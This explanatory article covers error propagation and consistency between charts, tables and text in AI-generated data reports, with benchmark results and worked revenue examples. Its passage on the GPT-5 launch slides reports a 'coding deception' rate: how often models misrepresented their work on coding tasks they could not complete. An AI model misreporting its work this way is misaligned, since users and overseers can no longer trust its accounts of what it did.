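# Error propagation between charts, tables, code results and text in AI-generated reports

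## The parts of a generated report and how they can disagree

AI models can turn a spreadsheet into a report with charts, tables, computed figures and prose. Each of these parts is a *component* of the report. Error propagation occurs when the model makes one component from another and carries over an error, as when a wrong bar in a chart leads to a wrong sentence about that bar. Errors do not always propagate, and a chart can be badly wrong while the paragraph under it is right, or the other way around.

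In *MM-ReportBench*, Lin and Tang (2026) had models write reports with charts from business tables, and checked 200 of the reports by hand. They found invented or misplaced numbers in 38.5% of them and charts that did not match their data in 22%. In one kind of mismatch, a line chart showed 20% growth where the table had 5%. Newer models have since surpassed the ones they tested, so today's rates may well be lower.

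### How a model makes a report with charts

OpenAI's help page *Data analysis with ChatGPT* describes the usual procedure. A user uploads a file and asks a question about it. For some tasks, the model then writes Python code and runs it in a notebook, which keeps the loaded data and earlier results available to later code. The code can produce a number, a table or a chart image, and the model then explains the results in prose. OpenAI advises users to review the code, outputs and assumptions before relying on them, and warns that ChatGPT may misread exact values in scanned files and pictures of tables.

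Suppose a spreadsheet lists a company's revenue over four quarters as 40, 44, 47 and 52 million dollars. These figures are the *source data*, the values from which the report's components should derive. To draw them as bars, the model writes a few lines of code that pass the quarters and the bar heights to a plotting library. The code can load the heights from the spreadsheet, or the model can type them in. The model writes a sentence such as "Revenue rose every quarter" separately. It might have the spreadsheet's figures, the finished chart, both or neither in its context at that point, so the sentence and the bars can come from different numbers.

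Some systems put more steps between the data and the text. In *EvidFuse* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a writing model pauses whenever it needs a chart and sends a request to a second model, which plans which tables to use and what kind of chart to draw. A tool then generates the plotting code and revises it after a model has looked at the picture. The second model adds a caption, and only then does the writing model continue. A number therefore passes through a plan, a program, a picture and a caption on its way from a table cell to a sentence, and it can change at any of these points. Lin and colleagues designed the system this way because, in their account, systems that finish all the text or all the charts first often end up with text and charts that do not match.

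### Correctness and consistency

Suppose the chart shows third-quarter revenue as 74 instead of 47, and the text under it reads "Revenue rose every quarter." That sentence is a *claim*, one checkable statement in the prose. It is true of the source data but contradicts the chart, where revenue drops from 74 to 52 in the fourth quarter.

*Correctness* means that a component agrees with the source data, so the claim is correct and the chart is not. A report that reproduces the company's revenue figures is correct in this sense even if the accountants entered them wrongly. *Consistency* means that the components agree with one another, whether or not they are correct, and this report lacks it. Lin and Tang test for the two properties separately. Three models query the source tables to verify the numbers in a report's text, and a different check compares the trends and values that the text describes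 with the chart.

With one chart and one claim, five outcomes are possible.

| Outcome | Third quarter on the chart | Claim in the text | Do chart and text agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 47 | "Revenue rose every quarter." | Yes |
| Chart wrong, text right | 74 | "Revenue rose every quarter." | No |
| Text wrong, chart right | 47 | "Revenue fell in the fourth quarter." | No |
| Both wrong, in disagreement | 74 | "Third-quarter revenue was $57 million." | No |
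| Both wrong, in agreement | 74 | "Revenue fell in the fourth quarter." | Yes |

If two components contradict each other, at least one of them doesn't match the source data, but the contradiction doesn't show which. An editor who has only the chart with the incorrect 74 and the correct sentence "Revenue rose every quarter" may well trust the chart, since charts look like evidence, and change the sentence to "Revenue peaked in the third quarter." The report is then consistent, but both the chart and the sentence are wrong.

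Agreement between the parts proves even less, because they can share the same error. The sentence "Revenue fell in the fourth quarter" is false whichever chart appears above it. Anyone who compares it with the correct chart will catch the error, but it matches the faulty chart, where the bars fall from 74 to 52. A model that wrote its text from that faulty chart would be likely to write this sentence. A consistency check therefore misses an error that has propagated in full, and only a comparison with the source data will find it.

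The table leaves out claims that depend little on the faulty bar. "Revenue was higher in the fourth quarter than in the first" is consistent with both the correct chart and the faulty one, so comparing it with the chart would not expose the 74 either. Claims differ a good deal in how large an error in the data it takes to make them false.

The true sentence under the false chart presumably came from the table or a guess, since a model that read the bars correctly could not have concluded that revenue rose every quarter. A reader will still assume that the sentence is based on the chart, because charts in reports are there to support the text. *Decoupling* means that a text's correctness does not depend on the component it appears to be based on. When a text is decoupled from a chart, an error in the chart does not make the text wrong, but a correct chart is also no evidence that the text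 is right.

Decoupling is hard to detect in a finished report. If the third bar had been at 47, the report would have looked the same whether or not the model used the chart to write its sentence. Even the visible mismatch is only weak evidence of decoupling, because the model may have misread the chart and stated the correct value by chance.

### Wrong numbers and wrong bars

A bar chart might show 74 instead of 47 because of a *value error* or a *drawing error*. In a value error, the chart receives the wrong number, perhaps because the model swapped the digits when it typed the bar heights into the code. The plotting library then draws that number accurately, so the label over the bar reads 74 and the bar reaches 74 on the axis. In a drawing error, the code contains the right number and the label reads 47, but the bar still reaches 74.

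A careful reader can catch the drawing error by comparing the label with the bar, but can't detect the value error from the chart alone. In *DEEPCHART*, Tang, Dong and colleagues (2026) call such undetected mistakes "hidden hallucinations". They divide chart-making into extracting values from documents, calculating the quantities to plot, and drawing. Value errors arise in the first two steps, and drawing errors in the third.

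Their results show that code that runs and a chart that looks fine are poor evidence that the underlying numbers are right. On one set of tasks, models had to chart figures from long market reports supplied as page images. Their code produced a chart 78% of the time, and the average pass rate on yes-or-no questions about the chart's look and its fit to the request was 45%. For recovering the right source numbers, the models averaged 0.149 on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores measure different things, and the one for source numbers is rough because it matches values without checking what they stand for, so the gap between them doesn't show how many charts look right but have wrong numbers.

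Drawing errors do not seem to be rare, even though a plotting library that receives 47 will normally draw a bar of 47. Tang and colleagues also gave models ready-made data, so that the models only had to draw the charts. When GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash drew these charts as web pages, 96% of the charts rendered, but the average pass rate on the questions was 57%. Some of the failures concern layout or ignored instructions and leave the data intact, but others are probably drawing errors of the kind that several groups have catalogued.

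*Where LLMs Fail with Visualization DSLs* (2026) examines charts that models specified in dedicated chart-description languages. Of the 964 charts that rendered, 548 failed at least one of eleven checks. One fault it names is "encoding mismatch", in which the right data end up in the wrong visual role. In one example, GPT-5 stored a risk band with each data point and set up a custom legend. Both were plausible places for this information, but the charting library does not take colours from either, so the picture did not convey the data, although the specification contained them.

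*RealChart2Code* (2026) found that proprietary models mostly fail by producing charts with the right structure but with a data series on the wrong axis or with the wrong visual attributes. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, more often wrote code that did not run, an error that is easy to notice. The paper also found that models often broke a correct part of a chart while making a requested change elsewhere, so checking only the changed part would miss the new error. *PlotGen-Bench* (2026) also reports errors of scale and size, in which a badly set axis or element distorts the chart's proportions.

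### The GPT-5 launch slides

OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in a livestream on 7 August 2025, and two of the slides contained opposite errors.

One slide compared models on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems. According to Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, GPT-5 scored 52.8% without extended reasoning and 74.9% with it, while the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 69.1% and 30.8%. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) noted that the bars for 69.1% and 30.8% were the same height, though the first should have been more than twice as tall. The bar for 52.8% was taller than the bar for 69.1%, nearly twice as tall by Landymore's estimate in *GPT-5 Launch Demo Plagued With Catastrophically Dumb Errors*, when it should have been about three quarters as tall.

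The labels on that slide were right. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives the same scores, 74.9% for GPT-5 and 69.1% for o3. GPT-5 with reasoning did beat o3 by about six points, but the bars were drawn incorrectly and made its lead look much larger.

The other slide was about "coding deception", the rate at which a model misrepresented its work on coding tasks that it could not complete. The labels gave 50.0% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for o3, but PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* pointed out that o3's bar was roughly three times as tall as GPT-5's. A strange scale does not explain the mismatch, since another pair of bars on the same slide, for 9% and 86.7%, was in proportion. OpenAI later corrected GPT-5's figure to 16.5%, which fits the bars, since 47.4 is 2.9 times 16.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the technical document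 that accompanied the launch, gives rates of 0.17 and 0.47. The wrong number was therefore in GPT-5's label but not in its bar, which was about right.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed the slides on human error and on staff who "were working late and were very tired", as Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for 'Mega Chart Screwup' from GPT-5 Launch* reported, so none of this is evidence about charts that AI models make. He also said that one slide had accurate numbers but wrong bars, while another had wrong numbers. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* reports that he called the accompanying blog post and the system card accurate. This is slightly inconsistent with the reports by Tech.co and Landymore that OpenAI had corrected the charts in the blog post, though Altman may have meant the corrected version.

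The label and the bar disagreed on both slides, but the error was in the bars on the SWE-bench slide and in the printed number on the deception slide. Someone with only the slides would probably have trusted the printed numbers and redrawn the bars to match. That repair gives the right chart for SWE-bench. For deception, it gives a consistent chart on which GPT-5 has a higher deception rate than o3, the reverse of what OpenAI had measured.

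In its launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 with reasoning was less deceptive than o3 "across the board". That claim contradicted the labels on the slide's bars but agreed with the bars' heights, so checking the slide against the post would have exposed the error only if the reader compared the claim with the labels.

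## How the order of production decides where an error goes

An error in one part of a report can cause an error in another only if the model used the first part to make the second. A graph can show these dependencies, with an arrow from each item to whatever the model made from it, such as from the spreadsheet to the chart or from the chart to a sentence. Errors spread in the direction of the arrows. If no chain of arrows leads from the chart to the text, a mistake in the chart cannot have caused a mistake in the text, even if the two are side by side.

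The order of production matters because a model can only work from what already exists. A paragraph written before the chart can't contain a value that the model misread from the chart. An error in earlier output can spread to later output, but it doesn't always, because a model may ignore a chart that is in its context. Finding out how often errors spread therefore takes experiments.

### Two faults in four arrangements

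Suppose again that third-quarter revenue was 47, and consider two ways for a 74 to get into the report. Someone may have typed 74 into the spreadsheet, so that the source table has a wrong cell. Or the spreadsheet may be right and the chart may have a drawing error that takes the bar up to 74. (In this comparison, "wrong" means wrong about the company, even if the report agrees with its source data.)

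When the model makes both the chart and the text from the table, an error in the table reaches both. If the table gives third-quarter revenue as $74 million instead of $47 million, the chart and the text will both show $74 million and agree with each other. If the table is correct but the model draws the bar at 74, the error stays in the chart because nothing else is made from it. The text still gives $47 million, so anyone who compares it with the bar will notice the conflict.

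If the model writes the text first and then draws a chart to fit it, these two faults still end up in the same places, but an error in the text has a different effect. A model that misreads 47 as 57 while writing will then draw a bar of 57, whereas a chart made from the table would have shown 47 and exposed the mistake.

A model can also make the chart first and write the text from it. The wrong value in the cell then passes through the chart into the text. The drawing error also gets into the text if the model judges the value by the height of the bar, but not if it reads the label, which still gives 47.

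Finally, the model can alternate between text and charts, writing a passage, making a chart, and then continuing the text with the chart in view. A drawing error can then affect the text after the chart but not the text before it. It may also spread to later charts, since a model that has just written about a collapse in fourth-quarter revenue may well ask for a chart of the causes.

The table holds if the model copies accurately, takes its values from the bars when it works from a chart, and mentions the third-quarter figure in the text.

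| Arrangement | Wrong cell in the table | Drawing error in the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Chart and text both from the table | Chart and text wrong, in agreement | Only the chart wrong, so the two disagree |
| Text first, chart to fit it | Chart and text wrong, in agreement | Only the chart wrong, so the two disagree |
| Chart first, text from the picture | Chart and text wrong, in agreement | Chart and text wrong, in agreement |
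| Chart and text in alternation | Chart and text wrong, in agreement | Chart and later text wrong; they agree with each other but not with the earlier text |

The wrong cell has the same effect in every arrangement, so comparing the chart with the text will never reveal it. Someone has to check the spreadsheet against something outside the report, such as the company's accounts. The drawing error doesn't affect the text if the model wrote the text from the table, so the chart and text disagree, which reveals the error. If the model writes the text from the finished chart, the two are more likely to agree, but comparing them is no longer a check on the drawing.

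### Systems that start with the text or the charts

Real systems don't always fit these arrangements neatly. *DataNarrative* (Islam, Laskar and colleagues, 2024) describes a text-first system that turns data tables into short illustrated stories. A language model takes notes on the tables, makes an outline, and then writes the story along with a specification of each chart's type, axis values and labels. Another program can draw the charts later. After each step, a second model compares the draft with its inputs, including the tables, and flags anything that needs correcting.

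These checks seem to help. Two annotators compared 100 of the system's stories with stories that the same model, GPT-4o, had written from a single prompt. On factual correctness, they preferred the system's stories 75% of the time and the others 11% of the time. Some errors still got through. One story about American voters showed 42% where the table had 59%, and its text put the peak of Republican enthusiasm in October 2010 instead of September 2018, when the table had it at 59%. Islam and colleagues list these as separate errors, but they may be connected, because without the 59% figure the peak would fall on a different date.

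The second model checks the specification before the chart is drawn, so it can catch a wrong value in the specification but not a drawing error. Some specifications, such as a request for a "multi-dimensional infographic", were also too vague to draw reliably, so the drawing step has to fill in the missing details.

*DeepAnalyze* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to do a whole data analysis by itself. The model reasons in text, inspects the data, writes Python code and receives the output, repeating these steps until it is ready to write the report. The EvidFuse paper (Lin and colleagues) treats DeepAnalyze as chart-first because the analysis and charts come before the report.

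DeepAnalyze, however, is closer to the arrangement where chart and text both come from the table. Its base model can only process text, so it receives what its code prints but not the finished chart. If the code correctly prints 47 but draws a bar of 74, the report will have the right number in its text and the wrong value in its chart. The training also does little to discourage such mismatches. For open-ended reports, Zhang and colleagues reward the model for the quality of the report, the number of steps it takes (up to ten) and the share of steps that succeed, with no separate reward for text that matches the charts.

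### EvidFuse and its rankings

Lin and colleagues object to both kinds of staged system. When the text comes first, its claims may not fit the charts generated later. When the charts come first, the text often doesn't make clear which figure supports which claim. They also argue that either order fixes the evidence too early, because a new question that comes up halfway through the report can't be answered with a new chart.

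This is a reasonable case for consistency, but it leaves out an advantage of the text-first order, in which a drawing error can't reach text that already exists. EvidFuse loses some of that protection because its writing model pauses for each chart, then continues with the chart and its caption in context. The caption-writing model is instructed to stick strictly to the chart, so if a bar is too tall, the caption may well describe it as drawn and pass the error to the writing model. The writing model also has an overview of the data from before it started, which gives it another way to find the correct value. The design doesn't determine which source it will use when the two conflict.

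A sample report that Lin and colleagues present as a success has a small problem of this kind. The report is about why women live longer than men, and its opening gives the gap in Belarus as nearly 9.5 years. The caption of a world map and the text after it give 9.33 years, while a later bar chart and the text beside it give 9.5. Each passage matches its own chart, so checking each pair separately would find no error, even though the report gives two values for what it presents as the same quantity.

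One reported failure shows that errors other than wrong numbers can propagate. The chart-making code kept crashing, so the writer received error messages or placeholders instead of images. It then asked for fewer and fewer charts, and the finished report on energy had only one, followed by pages of statistics with no supporting charts.

A check between steps could limit such damage. In *DataPraxis*, Jia, Shi and colleagues (2026) generate training tasks from long chains of analyses. Later steps reuse earlier findings, which they warn can spread errors. Before a finding can be reused, a validating model reviews the methods and evidence and checks whether the scripts reproduce the reported results. If errors remain after several rounds of revision, the system discards the update. EvidFuse also has a model review each chart, but that review is about how the chart looks.

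To test EvidFuse, Lin and colleagues took 20 reports from each of three publishers: Tableau Public, Our World in Data and USAFacts. They gave each system the tables behind a report and used the report's title as the request. The competitors were DataNarrative, DeepAnalyze and direct generation, in which a model writes the whole report in one go and marks where the charts should be. GPT-4.1 ranked the four results for each of the 60 reports from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) on six criteria, one of which was whether the text fits the charts. People ranked the results for half of the reports. These are the average ranks for text-chart consistency:

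| Judge and base model | Publisher | Direct generation | DataNarrative | DeepAnalyze | EvidFuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, smaller model | Tableau Public | 2.05 | 2.70 | 4.00 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4.1, smaller model | Our World in Data | 2.20 | 2.75 | 4.00 | 1.05 |
| GPT-4.1, smaller model | USAFacts | 2.65 | 2.20 | 4.00 | 1.15 |
| People, smaller model | Tableau Public | 3.70 | 2.10 | 2.40 | 1.80 |
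| People, smaller model | Our World in Data | 3.00 | 2.80 | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| People, smaller model | USAFacts | 3.60 | 2.40 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| People, larger models | Tableau Public | 2.23 | 2.70 | 4.00 | 1.07 |
| People, larger models | Our World in Data | 2.40 | 2.60 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| People, larger models | USAFacts | 2.37 | 2.70 | 3.87 | 1.07 |

EvidFuse ranks first in every row except one, where it ties with DeepAnalyze. The tie may be a misprint, because the four ranks in that row add up to 9.6 instead of 10. The judges agree much less about the other systems. With the smaller model, GPT-4.1 ranked DeepAnalyze last for all 60 reports, while people often ranked it second or better. Lin and colleagues take the human rankings as support for the automatic ones, but the two agree mainly on the winner.

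The order of production also may not explain much of this. DeepAnalyze ran on its own 8-billion-parameter model, while the other systems used models with 32 billion parameters or more. Direct generation and DataNarrative both write the text before the charts are drawn, yet direct generation did better than DataNarrative in five rows and worse in four.

The best evidence would come from running EvidFuse with its pauses switched off, so that it writes all the text first. Lin and colleagues report such a test, in which the consistency rank on the Tableau reports worsened from 1.8 to 2.4. However, most numbers in the results table for this test also appear in their table of human rankings, where they are listed for DataNarrative and DeepAnalyze. For Our World in Data, all six rows are identical in the two tables. At least one of the tables probably contains numbers from the wrong experiment,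 so neither this test nor the human rankings for the smaller model are strong evidence.

Even flawless rankings would not show how many mismatches each system makes, since a system could come first with two per report against another's three, or with twenty against thirty. The instructions for judging consistency also refer only to pairs of text and charts, not to the source tables, so a judge would have no reason to mark down text that repeats its chart's error. EvidFuse shows its writer each chart before the writer continues, so its text could easily repeat a chart's error, which this test would miss.

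### Multimodal DeepResearcher

*Multimodal DeepResearcher* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes another text-first system, which starts from a topic instead of a table. The system searches the web, takes notes, plans the report and writes all the text, putting a structured description wherever a chart should go. The description covers the overall layout, the scales that turn data into positions or colours, the data, and the marks, such as bars and lines. A model then writes code to draw the chart with D3, a JavaScript library.

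The description already contains the numbers, so a wrong value is present before the chart is drawn, and the later steps are unlikely to remove it. A second model comments on the visual quality of a screenshot of the chart, and the first model can revise the code up to three times. The second model sees only the screenshot, so it can spot a label that covers a bar but has nothing to compare the numbers with.

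Yang and colleagues compared their system's reports on 100 topics with those of a version of DataNarrative that used the same web research. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet writing the reports and GPT-4.1 judging them, their system won 82% of the comparisons and lost 16%. With open-weight models it won 55% and lost 40%, and it did worse than DataNarrative on coherence. Three people also compared reports on ten topics. Two preferred the new system on all ten, and the third preferred it on nine.

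The criteria were depth, organisation, verifiability and the quality and visual consistency of the charts. None of them measures the number of wrong values. The most common fault Yang and colleagues describe is overlapping elements, but they also show a map on which the model coloured regions red without adequate data for them.

Yue, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Chart Generation for Multimodal Deep Research*, later ran the system on the same 100 topics and had GPT-5.4 audit every number in its charts. Only 8.5% of the numbers matched the source given with the chart to within 10%. The auditing model searched the web for the rest and confirmed another 1.3%, but it found no matching evidence for 76.8%. That doesn't prove these numbers false, and Yue and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write the reports, while the original study used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The same reports scored 3.90 out of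 5 for overall quality, the highest of the seven systems compared, so the quality score doesn't depend much on whether anyone can trace the numbers.

A good win rate doesn't show that a report's numbers have a known source either. *CogGen* (2026) describes a system that adjusts its outline as it writes. The system beat Multimodal DeepResearcher in the paper's own evaluation on topics from Our World in Data, but it did no better in the audit, which confirmed about 9% of its chart values. A third system, TVIR, scored 4.31 out of 5 for the fit between figures and text, although the audit confirmed only 37% of its values. Text and charts can evidently fit together well even when most of the numbers have no known source.

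Yue and colleagues blame the order of work, in which these systems decide what a chart should show before they know whether the data exist. If the plan calls for five countries over ten years and the web has figures for only three of them, the system has to fill in the other two without a source. Checking afterwards doesn't help much. In a typical pipeline of this sort, it raised the share of supported values only from 11.1% to 19.2%. Deleting every chart that contained an unsupported value left an average of 1.45 charts per report, out of 6.

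Their own system changes its plan to fit the evidence. It searches for data, redesigns the chart if the data don't fit, and drops the chart if nothing works. After drawing the charts, it revises the claims in the outline to match the evidence before writing the text. The audit confirmed 86% of its chart values, compared with 70% when the redesign step was switched off. Most of the lead over Multimodal DeepResearcher must therefore come from something else, perhaps the rule that every chart value must be copied directly from a cited source.

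### Letting code insert the numbers

In some systems, a program inserts the numbers instead of the model. It calculates each value once, stores it, and puts it into both the chart and the text. If third-quarter revenue is $47 million, the stored 47 sets the height of the bar and fills the blank in the sentence "Third-quarter revenue was $__ million." As in the arrangement where the chart and text both come from the table, they share one source, but here no model copies the numbers.

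This prevents copying errors, such as swapping the digits of 47 or using one figure in the chart and another in the text. Such errors were a problem with older models. *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization* (2024) found that between 4% and 6.5% of the numbers in financial report summaries by Claude 2.0, Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 were wrong or had no basis in the source. Some were invented, and others were rounding or arithmetic mistakes.

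An early version of the method appears in *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (2024). If the model needs a number that the code hasn't produced directly, such as a value in different units, it can write a formula based on the code's output, with an explanation. If a value is missing, the model has instructions to write "[unknown]" instead of guessing, and the system then abandons the entire run. This is drastic, but it prevents the model from filling the gap with a made-up number.

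Inserting values by code does not prevent calculation errors. Suppose revenue grew from 40 to 52 over the year, an increase of 30%. A program that divides the increase by 52 instead of 40 gets 23% and puts that figure in both the chart and the text. As with a wrong cell in the table, the chart and text are both wrong but agree. Their agreement is no evidence that the figure is right, because the program supplies the same value to both whether or not it is correct. The chart can also still be drawn incorrectly.

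The words around the number can also be wrong. A program can insert both figures correctly into "Revenue fell from $47 million to $52 million." *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of mistake is common. In one of the methods tested, a model selected the findings and values, and a program printed them using a template. Of 119 reports on clinical trials that stated a clear direction, 17 (14.3%) reversed it, for instance by turning an increase into a decrease. The rate was 12% when the model wrote freely, so the template gave no protection against reversals.

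A subtler error is to print the right number in a sentence that misinterprets it. A brain imaging study found 10,041 connections that differed between people with obesity and people of normal weight, but only 8 remained after adjustment for body mass index, the measure that defines the groups. The data therefore don't support a template sentence that uses the 10,041 to present obesity as an effect separate from body mass index.

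Fan and colleagues therefore fix more than the number before the model writes anything. Their system records each permitted claim with its source, values, direction and how strongly the text may state it. A program prints this content, and the model adds only short connecting passages. None of the 116 trial reports with a clear direction reversed it. This test started from known directions, so it shows that the system preserved them in the text, not that it could have worked them out from the data. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the original analysis still pass into the report.

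Other safeguards cover even less of the text. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a research system that compares every number in a results table with the values its experiments measured, allowing a 1% difference for rounding. The system does not automatically check whether the code used the datasets, methods or statistical tests that the prose mentions. A table could therefore pass the check while the paragraph below it attributes its numbers to a test that the system never ran.

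## Which sentences survive an error in the data behind them

A sentence can be true even when a value it depends on is wrong. Suppose a model summarizing a company's year misreads third-quarter revenue as $48 million instead of $47 million. Its annual total will be $1 million too high, but its statement that revenue rose every quarter will still be correct.

A claim *survives* an error if it is true of both the correct and the faulty data, so a model working from the faulty data could still make the claim correctly. If a claim does not survive, the model will probably write a false one instead, such as an incorrect company total of $184 million. The *margin* of a claim is how far a value can be off before the claim becomes false.

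### Five claims about four quarters

The table lists five claims that are true of the real figures (40, 44, 47 and 52). It shows whether each is still true if the model misreads the 47 as 48, or as 74, the height of the misdrawn bar.

| Claim | 47 misread as 48 | 47 misread as 74 | Third-quarter values for which it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue rose every quarter. | Holds | Fails | Between 44 and 52 |
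| The fourth quarter was the highest. | Holds | Fails | Below 52 |
| The fourth quarter was 30% above the first. | Holds | Holds | Any |
| The total was $183 million. | Fails | Fails | Only 47 |
| The total exceeded $150 million. | Holds | Holds | Above 14 |

Four claims are still true with the smaller error, and two are still true with the larger one. A model that read 74 would also put the year's total at $210 million.

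How large an error a claim can withstand may depend on the error's direction. The claim that the total exceeded $150 million holds however much the model overstates the third-quarter figure, but fails if the model understates it by $33 million or more. That would take a gross mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point that turns 47 into 4.7. The 30% claim doesn't use the third-quarter figure, so no error in that figure can affect it.

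### Margins for different kinds of claim

A sentence that gives an exact value survives an error only if the correct value rounds to the same figure. "$47 million" covers anything from $46.5 million to $47.5 million. "Almost $50 million" covers a somewhat wider range but gives the reader less information.

A comparison can survive larger errors than an exact value can. The claim that *a* exceeds *b* survives if *a* is understated and *b* overstated by a combined total of less than *a* minus *b*. Revenue rose from 47 in the third quarter to 52 in the fourth, so the comparison survives if either figure alone is wrong by 3. If the third-quarter figure is 3 too high and the fourth-quarter figure 3 too low, the model receives 50 followed by 49 and reports a fall. Errors that affect both figures alike are less likely to change the comparison. For example, a model that reads a whole column as thousands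 instead of millions still gets every comparison within it right, even though the exact values are wrong.

"Revenue rose every quarter" is true only if each quarter's figure is higher than the one before. The third-quarter figure must therefore stay between its neighbours, so an error can lower it by less than 3 million or raise it by less than 5 million before the sentence becomes false. Looser claims about a trend are safer. "Revenue grew over the year" depends only on the first and last quarters. A straight line fitted to all four quarters rises by 3.9 million a quarter with the correct figures and by 6.6 million with 74 as the third-quarter figure, so a model that relies on the fitted line would still report an upward trend.

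Claims about the pace of a trend can be much more sensitive to errors. Revenue grew by 6.8% in the third quarter and 10.6% in the fourth, so growth picked up at the end of the year. If the model reads third-quarter revenue as 48 million instead of 47 million, it gets 9.1% and 8.3%, and will write that growth slowed. A misreading of one million left four of the five claims in the table intact, but it reverses this one because it raises one growth rate and lowers the next.

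*Do large language models scrutinise what they review* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted a similar range of errors in research manuscripts to see whether AI reviewers would notice. One error changed a 2.25-fold speed-up to a 2.5-fold one, which makes the exact value wrong, but a claim that the method is faster would still hold. Another was a statement that accuracy fell as models grew beyond a certain size, when the data showed it rising.

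An error in one value changes a total by the full amount of the error, but changes a mean of *n* values by that amount divided by *n*. Reading 74 for 47 raises the total by 27 and the quarterly mean by 6.75, from 45.75 to 52.5, but would raise a mean of a hundred values by only 0.27. A rounded mean can therefore stay correct when the total is wrong. For example, "Revenue averaged about $46 million a quarter" is still true if the model reads 48 for 47. The median is 45.5, halfway between the two middle values, and overstating the third quarter can't raise it above 48.

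A percentage change reacts differently to errors in the base and in the end value. If a figure rises from 40 in the first quarter to 52 in the fourth, it has grown by 30%. Misreading the 52 as 54 gives 35%, and misreading it as 50 gives 25%. An error of 2 in the base has a larger and less even effect, because the base is the divisor. Misreading the 40 as 42 gives 23.8%, and misreading it as 38 gives 36.8%. If the model drops a digit and reads the first quarter as 4, it will report growth of 1,200%, but misreading the fourth quarter as a smaller positive number cannot produce a fall of more than 100%.

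Whether a statement about a threshold survives an error depends on how far the result is from the threshold. The quarterly average exceeded $45 million by $0.75 million, so the statement that it was above $45 million would still hold if any one of the four quarters were understated by less than $3 million.

Sintos, Agarwal and Yang (2019), in *Selecting Data to Clean for Fact Checking*, treat claims based on data as calculations on values that may contain errors, and ask which values a fact-checker with little time should verify. One example is the claim that crimes have "gone up by more than 300 cases from last year". Verifying the figures for the two years settles whether it is true. The claim also implies that such a rise is unusual, which depends on figures for earlier years not given in the sentence. An error in those figures can make the implication wrong even if the sentence is true.

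It is hard to work out how much error a recommendation can survive, because it often depends on an interpretation of the figures as well as the figures themselves. Suppose a report advises a company to cut spending because revenue missed its target and growth is slowing. If the advice needs both reasons, it fails when either is wrong, so it can survive only as much error as the more fragile claim. If one reason would be enough, the advice can still hold when the other is wrong. Reports seldom explain whether both reasons are needed, or at what figure the advice would change.

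### Why the usual formula for errors doesn't fit true-or-false claims

Measurement science has a standard method for estimating how errors in the inputs of a calculation affect its result. Swain and Taylor, in *Numerical Construction of Likelihood Distributions and the Propagation of Errors*, describe it as an approximation based on slopes. For a result *f* calculated from inputs *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, it is

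Δ*f* ≈ (∂*f*/∂*x*₁) Δ*x*₁ + (∂*f*/∂*x*₂) Δ*x*₂ + …

Δ means the error in a quantity. Each ∂*f*/∂*x* is a slope, the rate at which the result changes as that input changes. The slope is 1 for a total and 1/*n* for a mean. For growth from 40 million to 52 million, it is 2.5 percentage points per million in the end value and −3.25 points per million in the base.

The method suits numerical results as long as the errors are small. If the model overstates the base by 2, the formula predicts that growth will come out 6.5 points too low, close to the actual 6.2. If the model reads the base as 4 instead of 40, the formula predicts growth of 147%, far from the actual 1,200%, because the slope changes so much between those two values. Swain and Taylor's conditions for using the method are that the errors are small enough for the omitted higher-order terms to be negligible, that the slopes can be calculated,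 and that the errors in the inputs and the result follow a normal distribution. Misread digits don't meet the last condition, since most readings are exactly right and a few are badly wrong.

Numerical results can also be very sensitive to small errors under some conditions. In *Confidence Interval and Uncertainty Propagation Analysis of SAFT-type Equations of State*, Walker, Mueller and Smirnova (2023) studied models that predict the properties of fluids. Near the critical point, where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable, small uncertainties in a model's parameters produced extremely large uncertainties in some predictions, such as the heat capacity.

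The formula gives no useful answer for a true-or-false claim. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the claim that the total exceeded $150 million has the value 1 for every total above $150 million and 0 for every total below it. The slope is zero on both sides, so the formula predicts that no error in the total will change the claim, which is wrong when an error moves the total across $150 million. The formula still works for the total itself, and one can then compare the error in the total with the total's distance from $150 million.

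Sintos and colleagues show that correctly checking a value can also make a true-or-false claim less certain. For example, suppose three unknown values are each either 0 or 1, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of being 1. The claim that they add up to less than 3 is false only if all three are 1, which has a probability of 1 in 24. If a fact-checker finds that the first value is 1, the probability that the claim is false doubles to 1 in 12. If the first value is 0, the claim is certainly true.

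Swain and Taylor recommend simulation where the formula fails. A program draws many sets of input values at random, according to how likely each is, and recalculates the result for each set. Swain and Taylor use this to find the spread of a numerical result, but the same program could count how often a claim is true.

### A revenue target of $185 million

Suppose the company's revenue target for the year was $185 million, so its actual revenue of $183 million fell $2 million short. If the model misreads $47 million as $50 million, it gets a total of $186 million and reports that the company beat its target.

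Four of the five claims in the table survive this error, and only the exact total is wrong. The error is small, at 6% of the quarter's revenue and 1.6% of the year's. But a reader checking whether the company met its target will get the wrong answer.

Now suppose the model misreads 47 as 37. This error is more than three times as large as the previous one, and it makes two of the five claims wrong, because in the misread data revenue no longer rises every quarter and the total comes to 173. The report still correctly concludes that the company missed its target. So neither the size of an error nor the share of correct sentences shows whether a conclusion holds. That depends on how close the conclusion is to changing and on the direction of the error, which is also a reason to weight some claims more heavily than others when grading a report.

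Accountants have a similar rule about errors in financial statements. A bulletin from the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, summarised in FindLaw's *Securities Litigation Alert*, rejects the use of a percentage test alone. A misstatement of less than 5% of earnings can still be important if, for example, it masks a change in a trend, hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations, or turns a loss into a profit.

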